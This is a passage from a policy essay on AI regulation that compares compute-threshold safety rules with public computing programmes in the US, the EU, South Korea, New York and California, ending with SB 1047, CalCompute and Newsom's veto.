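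The experiment shows that keeping a model closed is not enough to make it safe. It does not refute the point that releasing a model is irreversible, because OpenAI can shut down a customer's account or change its service, but nobody can recall a downloaded file.

The Anderljung paper even contained a rough hybrid package. It called for government support for widespread access to low-risk AI, computing resources for academic researchers, and subsidised access for developing countries that helped to control proliferation. Howard was not persuaded, because he wanted people to have full access to the most powerful models, and the paper offered wide access only to systems that regulators considered low-risk.

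### Testing the capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. In the licensing debate, the accusation could mean that companies asked for licences to keep rivals out, or that licences would protect the largest companies whatever anyone intended.

OpenAI mostly opposed real rules once lawmakers began to draft them, though if the claim about motive were right, the companies would have kept pressing for licences. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act, arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself and became so only in certain uses, an argument close to Howard's. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous". A few months later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,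 and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to fight state AI laws.

That record fits rather well with a kind of regulatory capture in which companies welcome regulation in general and then weaken each particular rule. It is hard to reconcile with a plan to use licences to keep out rivals. Mozilla still emphasised the harm to rivals in March 2024, when it accused leading AI companies of using fears of misuse to stifle competition and limit oversight, but its claim about oversight has held up better.

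Whatever anyone's motive, the cost of complying with a licence protects incumbents only if it stops companies that could otherwise have competed. With a threshold near 10²⁶ FLOP, a newcomer already needs well over $100 million for chips, so a few million more for testing would rarely keep it out. Delay and the regulator's discretion are more worrying. An agency that can refuse licences can keep out even a well-funded rival, and if it relies on the industry for its experts, it may come to share the industry's view of refusals. Anderljung and colleagues recognised this danger and suggested using independent experts, involving a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and making regulators wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated.

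The objection is much stronger against the framework Blumenthal and Hawley published, which would have applied to companies selling modest systems for high-risk uses. For those companies, a licence could easily cost more than training the system.

### Amodei's call for binding tests

In June 2026 the head of another leading company, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked for binding rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The testers could work for an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

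This is narrower than a development licence, since nobody would need permission to start training. It still goes well beyond the laws Anthropic had backed in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules, and that early legislation might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. That reasoning partly supports Howard, who had urged lawmakers not to hurry. But Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Amodei thought it might take only another year or two, and considered the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proof that the danger had arrived.

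Amodei had already faced the charge of capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a capture strategy based on fear-mongering. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, made a more careful case in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), a response to an earlier Amodei essay. He praised Amodei's caution but noted his financial stake, and warned that high compliance costs or vague safety standards favour established companies. Amodei had cited the California and New York laws as examples of rules that spare small developers, because key provisions apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Frazier reported that start-ups dispute that this frees them from higher compliance costs.

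Anthropic's record gives less reason to doubt its motives than OpenAI's does. It has supported several laws that bind it, although it took a mixed position on SB 1047. The tests Amodei wants would also apply to Anthropic's most valuable products. His call for tighter chip controls on China deserves more suspicion, because the controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do the company little harm.

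The effect would depend on details the essay leaves open, especially where the threshold is set and who pays the testers. A private tester with only a few possible customers would find it hard to fail one of them. Open-weight developers have a more basic problem, because Amodei wants companies with advanced models to protect their weights from theft and wants the government to be able to reverse a release. A developer that publishes its weights could not meet either demand, so above the threshold his plan might amount to a ban on open models. The access he offers in return would go to other countries. Democracies and countries willing to meet their standards would share chips and AI's economic benefits.

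## Laws that pair a compute threshold with public computing, 2023 to 2026

None of the licensing plans of 2023 became law. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government but not to get its permission. The order also directed the NSF to start a pilot of NAIRR, the national research cloud. By 2026, the European Union, South Korea and New York State also each had both a legal duty triggered by training compute and a publicly funded cluster.

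### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training or planning to train, how they protected the weights from theft and how the model had performed in safety tests. Cluster owners had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips.

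Section 5.2, which contains measures to promote innovation, sets a 90-day deadline for the NAIRR pilot. Neither section mentions the other, and different agencies administered them. The two were parts of one plan rather than a bargain, since an executive order needs no votes in Congress and Biden did not have to trade one for the other.

The NSF opened the pilot in January 2024 with help from Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). Nvidia pledged about $30 million in computing and support, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. AI Now had warned of a public subsidy to these companies. Their donations to the pilot answer that concern, but not the concern about researchers depending on their tools.

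CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* put the pilot's initial capacity at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or roughly 5,000 H100s. Most of the machines were available to AI projects for only part of the year, so CSET estimated that the pilot could provide about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That is around a thirtieth of the reporting threshold, too little to train a general-purpose model large enough to report even if one team had received all of it.

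A well-funded laboratory could have crossed the order's lower threshold for biology models, 10²³ FLOP. A run of that size would have used about 3% of the pilot's total compute. It takes about 70,000 hours on one H100, which would cost roughly $140,000 at $2 an hour. But the order required only "companies" to report models, while its clause on clusters also covered individuals and other organisations. A university that trained a large protein model on NAIRR therefore probably had nothing to report. Heim and Anderljung's 2022 proposal would have closed this gap, because it tied the strictness of review to the size of a project's allocation.

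### What happened after January 2025

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation ended the federal reporting requirement.

An NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the NAIRR pilot was still operating despite the revocation, and Trump's AI Action Plan later gave it a role in building partnerships with companies. The official reasons for the programme changed. Biden's order had placed the pilot among steps to promote "safe, responsible, fair, privacy-protecting, and trustworthy AI systems", while NSF emphasised American leadership in science and technology when it announced a permanent operations centre in 2026. The programme was easy for a new administration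 to adopt because the same computers could serve either purpose.

The surviving version of NAIRR is much smaller than its task force had planned. In September 2025 the agency invited bids to run the operations centre. A year later it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with a centre in Texas, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force wanted for an operator. The award pays for coordination and management but not for research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's grant listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so federal agencies, universities and donors still have to supply the machines.

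The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, in its first two and a half years. Trump asked for $3.9 billion for its entire parent agency, the NSF, in fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The Senate committee's bill for that year included $30 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). That is less than a tenth of the yearly amount in the task force's plan.

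NAIRR also lacks a permanent basis in law. The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in July 2023, would provide one. The current House version would rely on donations from agencies and industry rather than new federal money, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. That version has passed committee (House Science Committee, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

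The restrictive half of the pairing returned in 2026 in voluntary form. That April, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, which alarmed officials, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

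In the same week two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combined a compute threshold with public computing in one discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its first title set transparency and audit rules for models above 10²⁶ operations, and section 423 dealt with NAIRR. The rules on models covered any "entity" with more than $50 million in annual revenue. Unlike Biden's order, the draft could therefore apply to a large university, although none was close to the compute threshold.

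The draft gave Congress an obvious chance to trade access for restriction, but on July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the frontier rules as a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte was already a lead sponsor of the CREATE AI Act, so he wanted both policies but chose to seek votes for them separately. He may have done so only because narrow bills are often easier to pass. Still, if he had expected NAIRR to win over opponents of the frontier rules, he would have had a good reason to keep the two together.

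### The European Union

The EU's compute threshold and its supercomputers have separate legal histories. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators added most of its rules on general-purpose models in 2023. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the Commission and can try to rebut the presumption. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report incidents. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later.

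In January 2024, less than seven weeks after the political agreement on the act, the Commission announced the AI Factories, centres built around public supercomputers where start-ups and researchers get computing time, data and technical help. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member countries jointly buy supercomputers, runs the programme. The Commission presented the factories as help for European developers who would have to comply with the act, so the timing was deliberate, but neither law depends on the other.

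Mistral, a French company, offers a rough test of whether companies given access to public computing will accept regulation. It released its first model in September 2023 and thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, for their resources. That autumn it lobbied against binding rules for the models underlying AI products. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position and proposed codes of conduct. They asked for weaker rules, not more supercomputer time, though all three governments eventually accepted the AI Act. In July 2025, when 13 AI Factories had already been selected, Mistral's chief executive joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the act.

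By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 AI factories. The Commission puts investment in supercomputers and factories at €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Even so, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. It describes EU strategies as increasingly ambitious but too small and slow to compete.

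The AI Act's duties fall on whoever puts a model on the European market, no matter who owns the computers. Most users of the factories will not be affected. A company can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours through a fast application process, which at H100 speeds is about 7 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold. But the whole of JUPITER could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days, so a very large project could cross the European threshold on a public machine. Its developer would then face the full set of duties, unless it kept the model solely for scientific research, which the act exempts. No user of the NAIRR pilot could have crossed the American threshold with the computing the pilot offered.

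### South Korea

South Korea came closest to combining a compute threshold and support for public computing in one law. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024, and the act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 requires developers of very large systems to assess and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A government decree set the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ FLOP. Article 25 directs the government to promote AI data centres and help small firms and research institutes use them.

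Legislators merged 19 bills into the act, and most of its provisions promote the industry. Lawmakers seem more likely to have added safety duties to a development law than to have offered subsidies to obtain them. The money for chips came from separate budgets. A supplementary budget in May 2025 provided 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion), and the ministry chose Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to buy and host 13,136 Nvidia GPUs. The 2026 budget added about 2.1 trillion won for another 15,000.

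South Korea's compute threshold and public computing program both survived a year of political upheaval. The Assembly passed the act twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. An acting president announced the first chip purchases, and Lee Jae-myung expanded them after winning the election of June 2025. Lee's government let the act take effect on schedule but suspended fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

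The threshold has so far been well above the compute that Korean developers use to train models with state support. SK Telecom developed A.X K1 under a government programme for home-grown AI. The model uses 33 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 6 × (33 × 10⁹) × 10¹³, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the amount that triggers Article 32. Developers who use the state's chips get no exemption, but at this scale they hardly need one. The threshold met little opposition, so the government had little need to offer chips to win support for it. Korean start-ups complained mainly about the act's duties to label AI-generated content and its rules for high-impact uses such as hiring, which apply to models of any size.

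### New York

New York's cluster came first. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the Empire AI consortium in January 2024, and the state budget funded it that spring. Its members are universities and a private research institute, and its computers are at the University at Buffalo. The state, the members and donors have together committed more than $500 million.

State legislators introduced the RAISE Act a year later, as a separate project. The version they passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death of 100 people. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million. Hochul signed the bill in December only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite much of it to resemble a new California law. The rewrite dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1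 million. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law from January 1, 2027.

The act is unlikely to affect Empire AI's members. Their first machine, Alpha, has 96 H100s, and its successor, Beta, has 288 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. If each Blackwell does the work of two H100s, Beta would need almost 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The June 2025 bill also exempted universities engaged in academic research.

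The RAISE Act may never take full effect. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). However, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A successful challenge could strike down the RAISE Act without affecting Empire AI, because a state can buy computers for its universities without having the power to regulate the AI industry.

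### The four packages compared

| Government | Restriction | Access programme | Money committed | Capacity delivered | When one half lost support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Reporting above 10²⁶ operations, 2023 to January 2025 | NAIRR pilot, then operations centre | $35 million over five years for the centre; computing from agencies and donors | About 5,000 H100-equivalents at launch, mostly part-time | Trump revoked the reporting duty; NAIRR continued on a small budget |
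| European Union | Safety duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, from August 2025 | AI Factories | €10 billion for 2021–2027, including supercomputers | 19 sites chosen; about 24,000 chips in the largest machine | Companies asked for a pause; the threshold duties began on time |
| South Korea | Safety duties above 10²⁶ FLOP, from January 2026 | State purchase of GPUs | 1.46 trillion won in 2025, about 2.1 trillion in 2026 | 13,136 GPUs in the first purchase | Neither half fell; the government suspended fines |
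| New York | Transparency and incident reporting above 10²⁶ operations, from January 2027 | Empire AI | More than $500 million, public and private | 96 H100s, then 288 Blackwell GPUs | Hochul obtained a weaker law; the cluster kept growing |

### Do subsidies outlast restrictions?

The American and New York cases suggest that public computing programs are more durable than reporting rules. A plausible reason is that a subsidy creates users who will defend it. NAIRR has hundreds of research teams and more than 25 private partners, some of which sell the chips and cloud services that researchers learn to use. A reporting rule protects the public from a harm that may never happen, so few voters would notice if it were gone.

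Britain is a counterexample. In August 2024 its new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, while the country's AI Safety Institute kept operating. Ministers revived the Edinburgh project the following year. A large, unfunded promise is easy for a government to cut when it wants savings, and NAIRR may have survived partly because it cost so little. Restrictions can last as well. The American chip controls of October 2022 outlasted Biden's presidency because both parties wanted to stay ahead of China, though Trump loosened them.

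Legal form explains more of the pattern. Of the four restrictions, only the one that rested on an executive order disappeared, because the next president could cancel it with a signature. The European and Korean duties are in statutes and took effect on schedule. The instruction to create the NAIRR pilot was in the same cancelled order, but the pilot survived because of its budget. The NSF had long paid for research computing out of its general funds, and partners were donating much of the rest, so the pilot could continue without an order. The Commerce Department had no similar reason to keep demanding reports that the president no longer wanted.

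It may also matter who runs the compute threshold and the public computing program. In Washington and New York, separate agencies ran them, and one could fail without affecting the other. In South Korea, a single ministry handles both. In the EU, the Commission's digital department houses the office that enforces the threshold and also represents the Commission in EuroHPC. The threshold and the computing program have both survived in South Korea and the EU. However, these are also the two cases with national or EU-wide statutes, so the effect of shared administration cannot be separated from that of legislation with only four cases.

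Industry pressure explains why restrictions get weaker better than it explains why they disappear. Technology companies lobbied Hochul over the RAISE Act and got a milder law, but not a veto. The European executives wanted a two-year pause, but the duties for general-purpose models still started the next month, although the Commission later proposed to delay other parts of the EU's AI Act. Companies rarely campaign against public supercomputers, so over time their pressure falls mostly on the restrictions in a package.

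A government could link the two parts of such a law by attaching conditions to public computing time. Davies and Vipra recommend that public programmes explore conditions on access, mainly to stop private firms from capturing the value of public investment. Safety reviews could be another condition, and would apply for as long as the subsidy lasted. They would cover a biology laboratory working on a risky protein model, but not the developers that the 10²⁶ threshold was written for, because those companies have their own clusters and do not need to apply.

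## California's SB 1047 and the CalCompute cluster, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, three months after Biden's reporting rule. The bill combined a compute threshold with a public computing cluster called CalCompute, so legislators who wanted one had to vote for the other. It therefore tested the hybrid package more directly than the federal, European or New York programmes, which kept the two separate.

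### What large developers would have had to do

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a newly trained model was covered only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model trained further on new data, was covered if it started from a covered model and the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. No model had yet reached the $100 million mark when the Assembly voted in August, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

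From 2027 a state agency could have changed both compute figures every year, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. This would have protected small developers, because no regulator could have extended the law to a company that spent less than $100 million on a training run. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, so if the rental price had fallen below about $1.44 an hour, the run would have cost less than $100 million and the law would no longer have covered it.

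Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol, which was a written plan for testing whether the model, or a modified version of it, could cause severe harm. The developer could decide much of the plan's content. Before releasing the model, the developer had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" remained.

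Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes a model committed with little human supervision. From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the state's Attorney General.

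The Attorney General could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $150 million of compute, the maximum would be $15 million for the first violation and $45 million for a later one. A court could also award damages. The court would judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of companies that built similarly powerful models, so a catastrophe alone would not prove that the developer had broken the law.

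The bill also covered cloud companies that ran a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, the same threshold that triggered reporting under Biden's order. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the company had to verify the customer's identity, ask about the purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. It also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. A first violation would cost at most $50,000.

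SB 1047 would not have required permits, so it was milder than the licensing plans of 2023. But it would have gone well beyond requiring disclosure, because it banned the release of dangerous models. New York later removed a similar ban from its RAISE Act.

### What CalCompute would have been

The June version of the bill would have required California's Department of Technology to create CalCompute with the help of consultants. The cluster's first aim was research on deploying large models safely, and Wiener also wanted start-ups, researchers and community groups to use it. The consultants would have had to propose a way to judge the harm a project's results might later cause. This resembles the project reviews Heim and Anderljung had wanted for the national research cloud.

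The bill's final text was more modest, calling for a 14-member consortium to write a framework for the cluster by January 1, 2026, covering its cost, possible funding sources, and who should get computing time. The members would come from universities, national laboratories, labour organisations, consumer and ethics groups, and other fields. They were to place CalCompute within the University of California if possible, and the university could accept private donations for it.

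The bill called for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform". This would have met part of AI Now's objection to the national research cloud, because California would not have rented computing time from Amazon or Microsoft. The state would still have needed chips from an outside supplier.

The legislature gave CalCompute no money, either for the consortium's study or for chips. The CalCompute section would take effect only if a later state budget funded it, whereas the developers' duties did not depend on that funding. New York, by contrast, had already funded Empire AI.

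### A university fine-tunes an open model for $2 million

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model, and a university laboratory spends $2 million fine-tuning it for medical research on rented H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that pays for a million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The laboratory would reach a fifth of the bill's spending threshold for fine-tuning and about a twentieth of its compute threshold.

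The laboratory would have no duties under the bill unless it met both conditions, which would make it a "developer" that had to write a protocol and hire an auditor. At $2 an hour, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $42 million, so very few universities would come close. Even then, a public university might be exempt, because the bill placed its duties on a "person", which it defined as an individual or a nongovernmental body. Stanford would fit that definition, but the University of California probably would not.

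The original developer's main duties come before release. Its protocol must describe how it tests for the risks of later modifications, including cheap ones. After release, it must be able to shut down the copies it controls, but it doesn't need a way to shut down the laboratory's model, which it doesn't control.

It is less clear whether the developer would have been liable for what the laboratory did. The bill made developers responsible for their models and for some "derivatives" of them. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the laboratory's model would not have been one. However, if someone had used that model to make a weapon, the Attorney General could still have argued that publishing the original had materially enabled the harm, and a court would have had to decide.

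The cloud provider would not have to check this customer, because $2 million of computing is not enough to train or fine-tune a covered model. A large provider would still have to write procedures for customers who use enough to do so.

The same laboratory would have caused the original developer more trouble under the June version, which counted every copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a derivative, regardless of what the fine-tuning cost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed that version in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range. OpenAI had said that its models began to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, while a leaked estimate put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens.

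The $10 million floor relieved developers of responsibility for thousands of small projects, but those projects could still cause harm. Under the final text, protection against someone cheaply removing a model's safety training depended almost entirely on what the original developer tested before release.

### Three sponsors and their reasons

Three organisations sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund belongs to the group behind the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, emphasised national security and public safety. Economic Security California Action (2024), which campaigns against concentrated economic power, gave CalCompute much more prominence than the other two did. Its announcement of the first Senate vote had a subtitle about the cluster, and its director, Teri Olle, said CalCompute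 would serve people "who do not have hundreds of millions to invest".

Olle also welcomed the safety tests as a way to make the biggest companies serve the public. The Action Fund told legislators that the bill would help academics and start-ups compete on more equal terms. So people who feared dangerous AI and people who objected to corporate power worked together on the bill, which they had rarely done in 2023.

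By June the committee had registered 39 supporters, including the sponsors. Many were AI safety groups or small AI companies, and Chapman University was the only university. The list also included the state council of the Service Employees International Union. It doesn't include reasons for support, but the union may have liked CalCompute because the June version of the bill called for an explanation of how the cluster would help keep technology workers in public jobs.

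### Amendments and votes

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, before most of the public fight. Wiener then accepted two large rounds of changes, in June and August.

| Provision | June 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| State oversight | A Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency writes rules, which a nine-member board must approve |
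| Duty to prevent critical harm | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Audits | An accredited auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 | A yearly audit from 2026, with no certificate required |
| Fine-tuned copies below 3 × 10²⁵ operations | All count as derivatives | Only those costing more than $10 million count |
| Prices for models and cloud computing | Public and uniform, with discounts allowed for academics | No rule |
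| CalCompute | The Department of Technology creates the cluster | A consortium designs it if a budget provides money |

Several of these changes followed a July letter from Anthropic (2024). The company would not support the bill as it stood, because the state could sue over the content of a safety plan before any harm had occurred. It wanted companies to write their own plans and face liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic also asked for the $10 million floor on fine-tuning and for an end to the pricing rule, which it considered unrelated to catastrophic risk.

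Deleting the pricing rule weakened the bill's provisions for wider access. The rule would have stopped cloud companies from giving favoured customers secret deals, and it did not depend on a state cluster. With CalCompute reduced to a plan, little in the final bill would have widened access on its own.

On August 21 Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It estimated that the new text was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. The legislature had narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred but kept two provisions Anthropic disliked, the 72-hour reporting deadline and the checks on cloud customers.

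The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the final text 30 to 9 the next day, according to California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the cluster. Nine senators voted no, up from one in May, even though the bill had become milder.

### What a public cluster could answer

CalCompute offered the most to people who said universities were falling behind, but one of them, Fei-Fei Li, opposed SB 1047. Li had helped lead Stanford's campaign for a national research cloud. In *Fortune* that August, she argued that the bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse, discourage open releases and damage academic research, which already had too little data and computing power. She also had a business interest as a co-founder of the AI start-up World Labs.

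A well-funded CalCompute could have given Li's colleagues more computing power, but not the weights of a model that its developer decided not to publish. Academics depend on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. Even a cluster as large as the one behind the NAIRR pilot, about 5,000 H100s running full-time, would need around 19 months to train a replacement at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Researchers from Stanford, the University of Southern California and seven campuses of the University of California, which was supposed to host the cluster, also opposed the bill, according to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). Other academics supported it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all warned publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

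The open-source objection, familiar from the licensing debate, became more specific in California. The state's Chamber of Commerce argued that developers could be liable for uses they could not foresee or block, and that this risk and the shutdown rule would make it harder to release models openly. Free computing time from the state would solve neither problem, since an open-weight developer would face the same liability whether or not it paid for its chips.

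Supporters responded by amending the bill in June to limit the shutdown requirement to copies of a model under the developer's control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would contain no kill switch. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and it reserved a seat on the new board for someone from the open-source community.

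This solved the shutdown problem but not the liability problem. A company considering open release of a covered model would still have had to judge whether strangers, who could cheaply remove its safeguards, could turn it into a weapon. The cautious choice would often have been to keep the model closed, which the bill's safety supporters saw as a reason to have the rule. The conflict between liability and open release was real, but it affected only models larger than any that existed at the time.

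Start-up investors complained mostly about uncertainty. Andreessen Horowitz objected that summer to what it called arbitrary and shifting thresholds. Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 100 founders who wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI instead of those who build it. The Chamber of Commerce's newsletter promoted a study by Encina Advisors predicting that large parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave.

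That forecast is hard to believe, because the bill exempted every company spending less than $100 million on a training run. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that the bill was a "light touch" that wrote into law promises the largest companies had already made. That reply is convincing for start-ups that develop their own models, but weaker for those that build products on other companies' open models, because they would suffer if those companies stopped publishing. CalCompute might have helped them run or adapt the models still available, but founders could not plan around a cluster that had no budget or opening date.

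A stronger objection was that the duties themselves were vague. Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* pointed out that experts still disagreed about good safety practice, so a company could not know in advance what the law would demand. Anthropic made much the same point in July and proposed letting companies experiment and judging them afterwards, which is roughly how a "reasonable care" standard works. Such a standard can adapt to new research, but a company learns exactly what it requires only after a lawsuit.

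The largest companies had other complaints. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI and said the bill created legal uncertainty, while Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, as Nidumolu reported for Reuters. Both companies had far more computing power than the state could have offered, so CalCompute gave them no reason to support the bill.

House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but told the Assembly Speaker that substantial problems remained. Anthropic agreed that national security rules might be a federal matter, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

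One objection did concern the unequal distribution of power that CalCompute was meant to reduce. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued in June that the bill favoured the largest existing models and products derived from them, which would leave fewer new competitors. A public cluster was a sensible response in principle, but the bill left open whether CalCompute would have a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, and a competitor at the frontier needed tens of millions of H100-hours.

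### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their risk. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

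The governor agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a disaster before regulating catastrophic risk, and said the state might well need to act alone if Congress did nothing. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

Newsom's objection to a size threshold is difficult for any hybrid package to address, because the high threshold kept universities and small companies out of the bill. A rule based on how people use AI might cover a dangerous small model, but it could also apply to a hospital's software supplier or a university laboratory with a $2 million budget. The more closely a law is based on risk, the harder it is to promise to exempt everyone below a certain level of compute.

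CalCompute failed along with the safety rules, although the governor never mentioned it. A California governor can strike out individual spending items but must accept or reject the rest of a bill as a whole, so he could not approve CalCompute alone. He appointed Li to a group of experts that would advise on new rules. The legislature did not override the veto.

### Did CalCompute change anyone's position?

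The best evidence that CalCompute broadened support for the bill is the position of Economic Security California Action. The group cited CalCompute as one of its main reasons for backing the bill, and CalCompute helped connect the AI safety campaign to people who worried about corporate power. This is evidence of a wider coalition, but since the group was a sponsor, its support does not show that any opponent gave way.

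Anthropic is the clearest example of an organisation that changed its position on the bill. It did so after legislators narrowed the safety rules, and neither of its letters mentioned CalCompute. Because Anthropic had its own computing, that omission is little evidence of what the cluster meant to others. The opposition of Li and the University of California researchers is better evidence, because they belonged to the group with the most to gain from the cluster.

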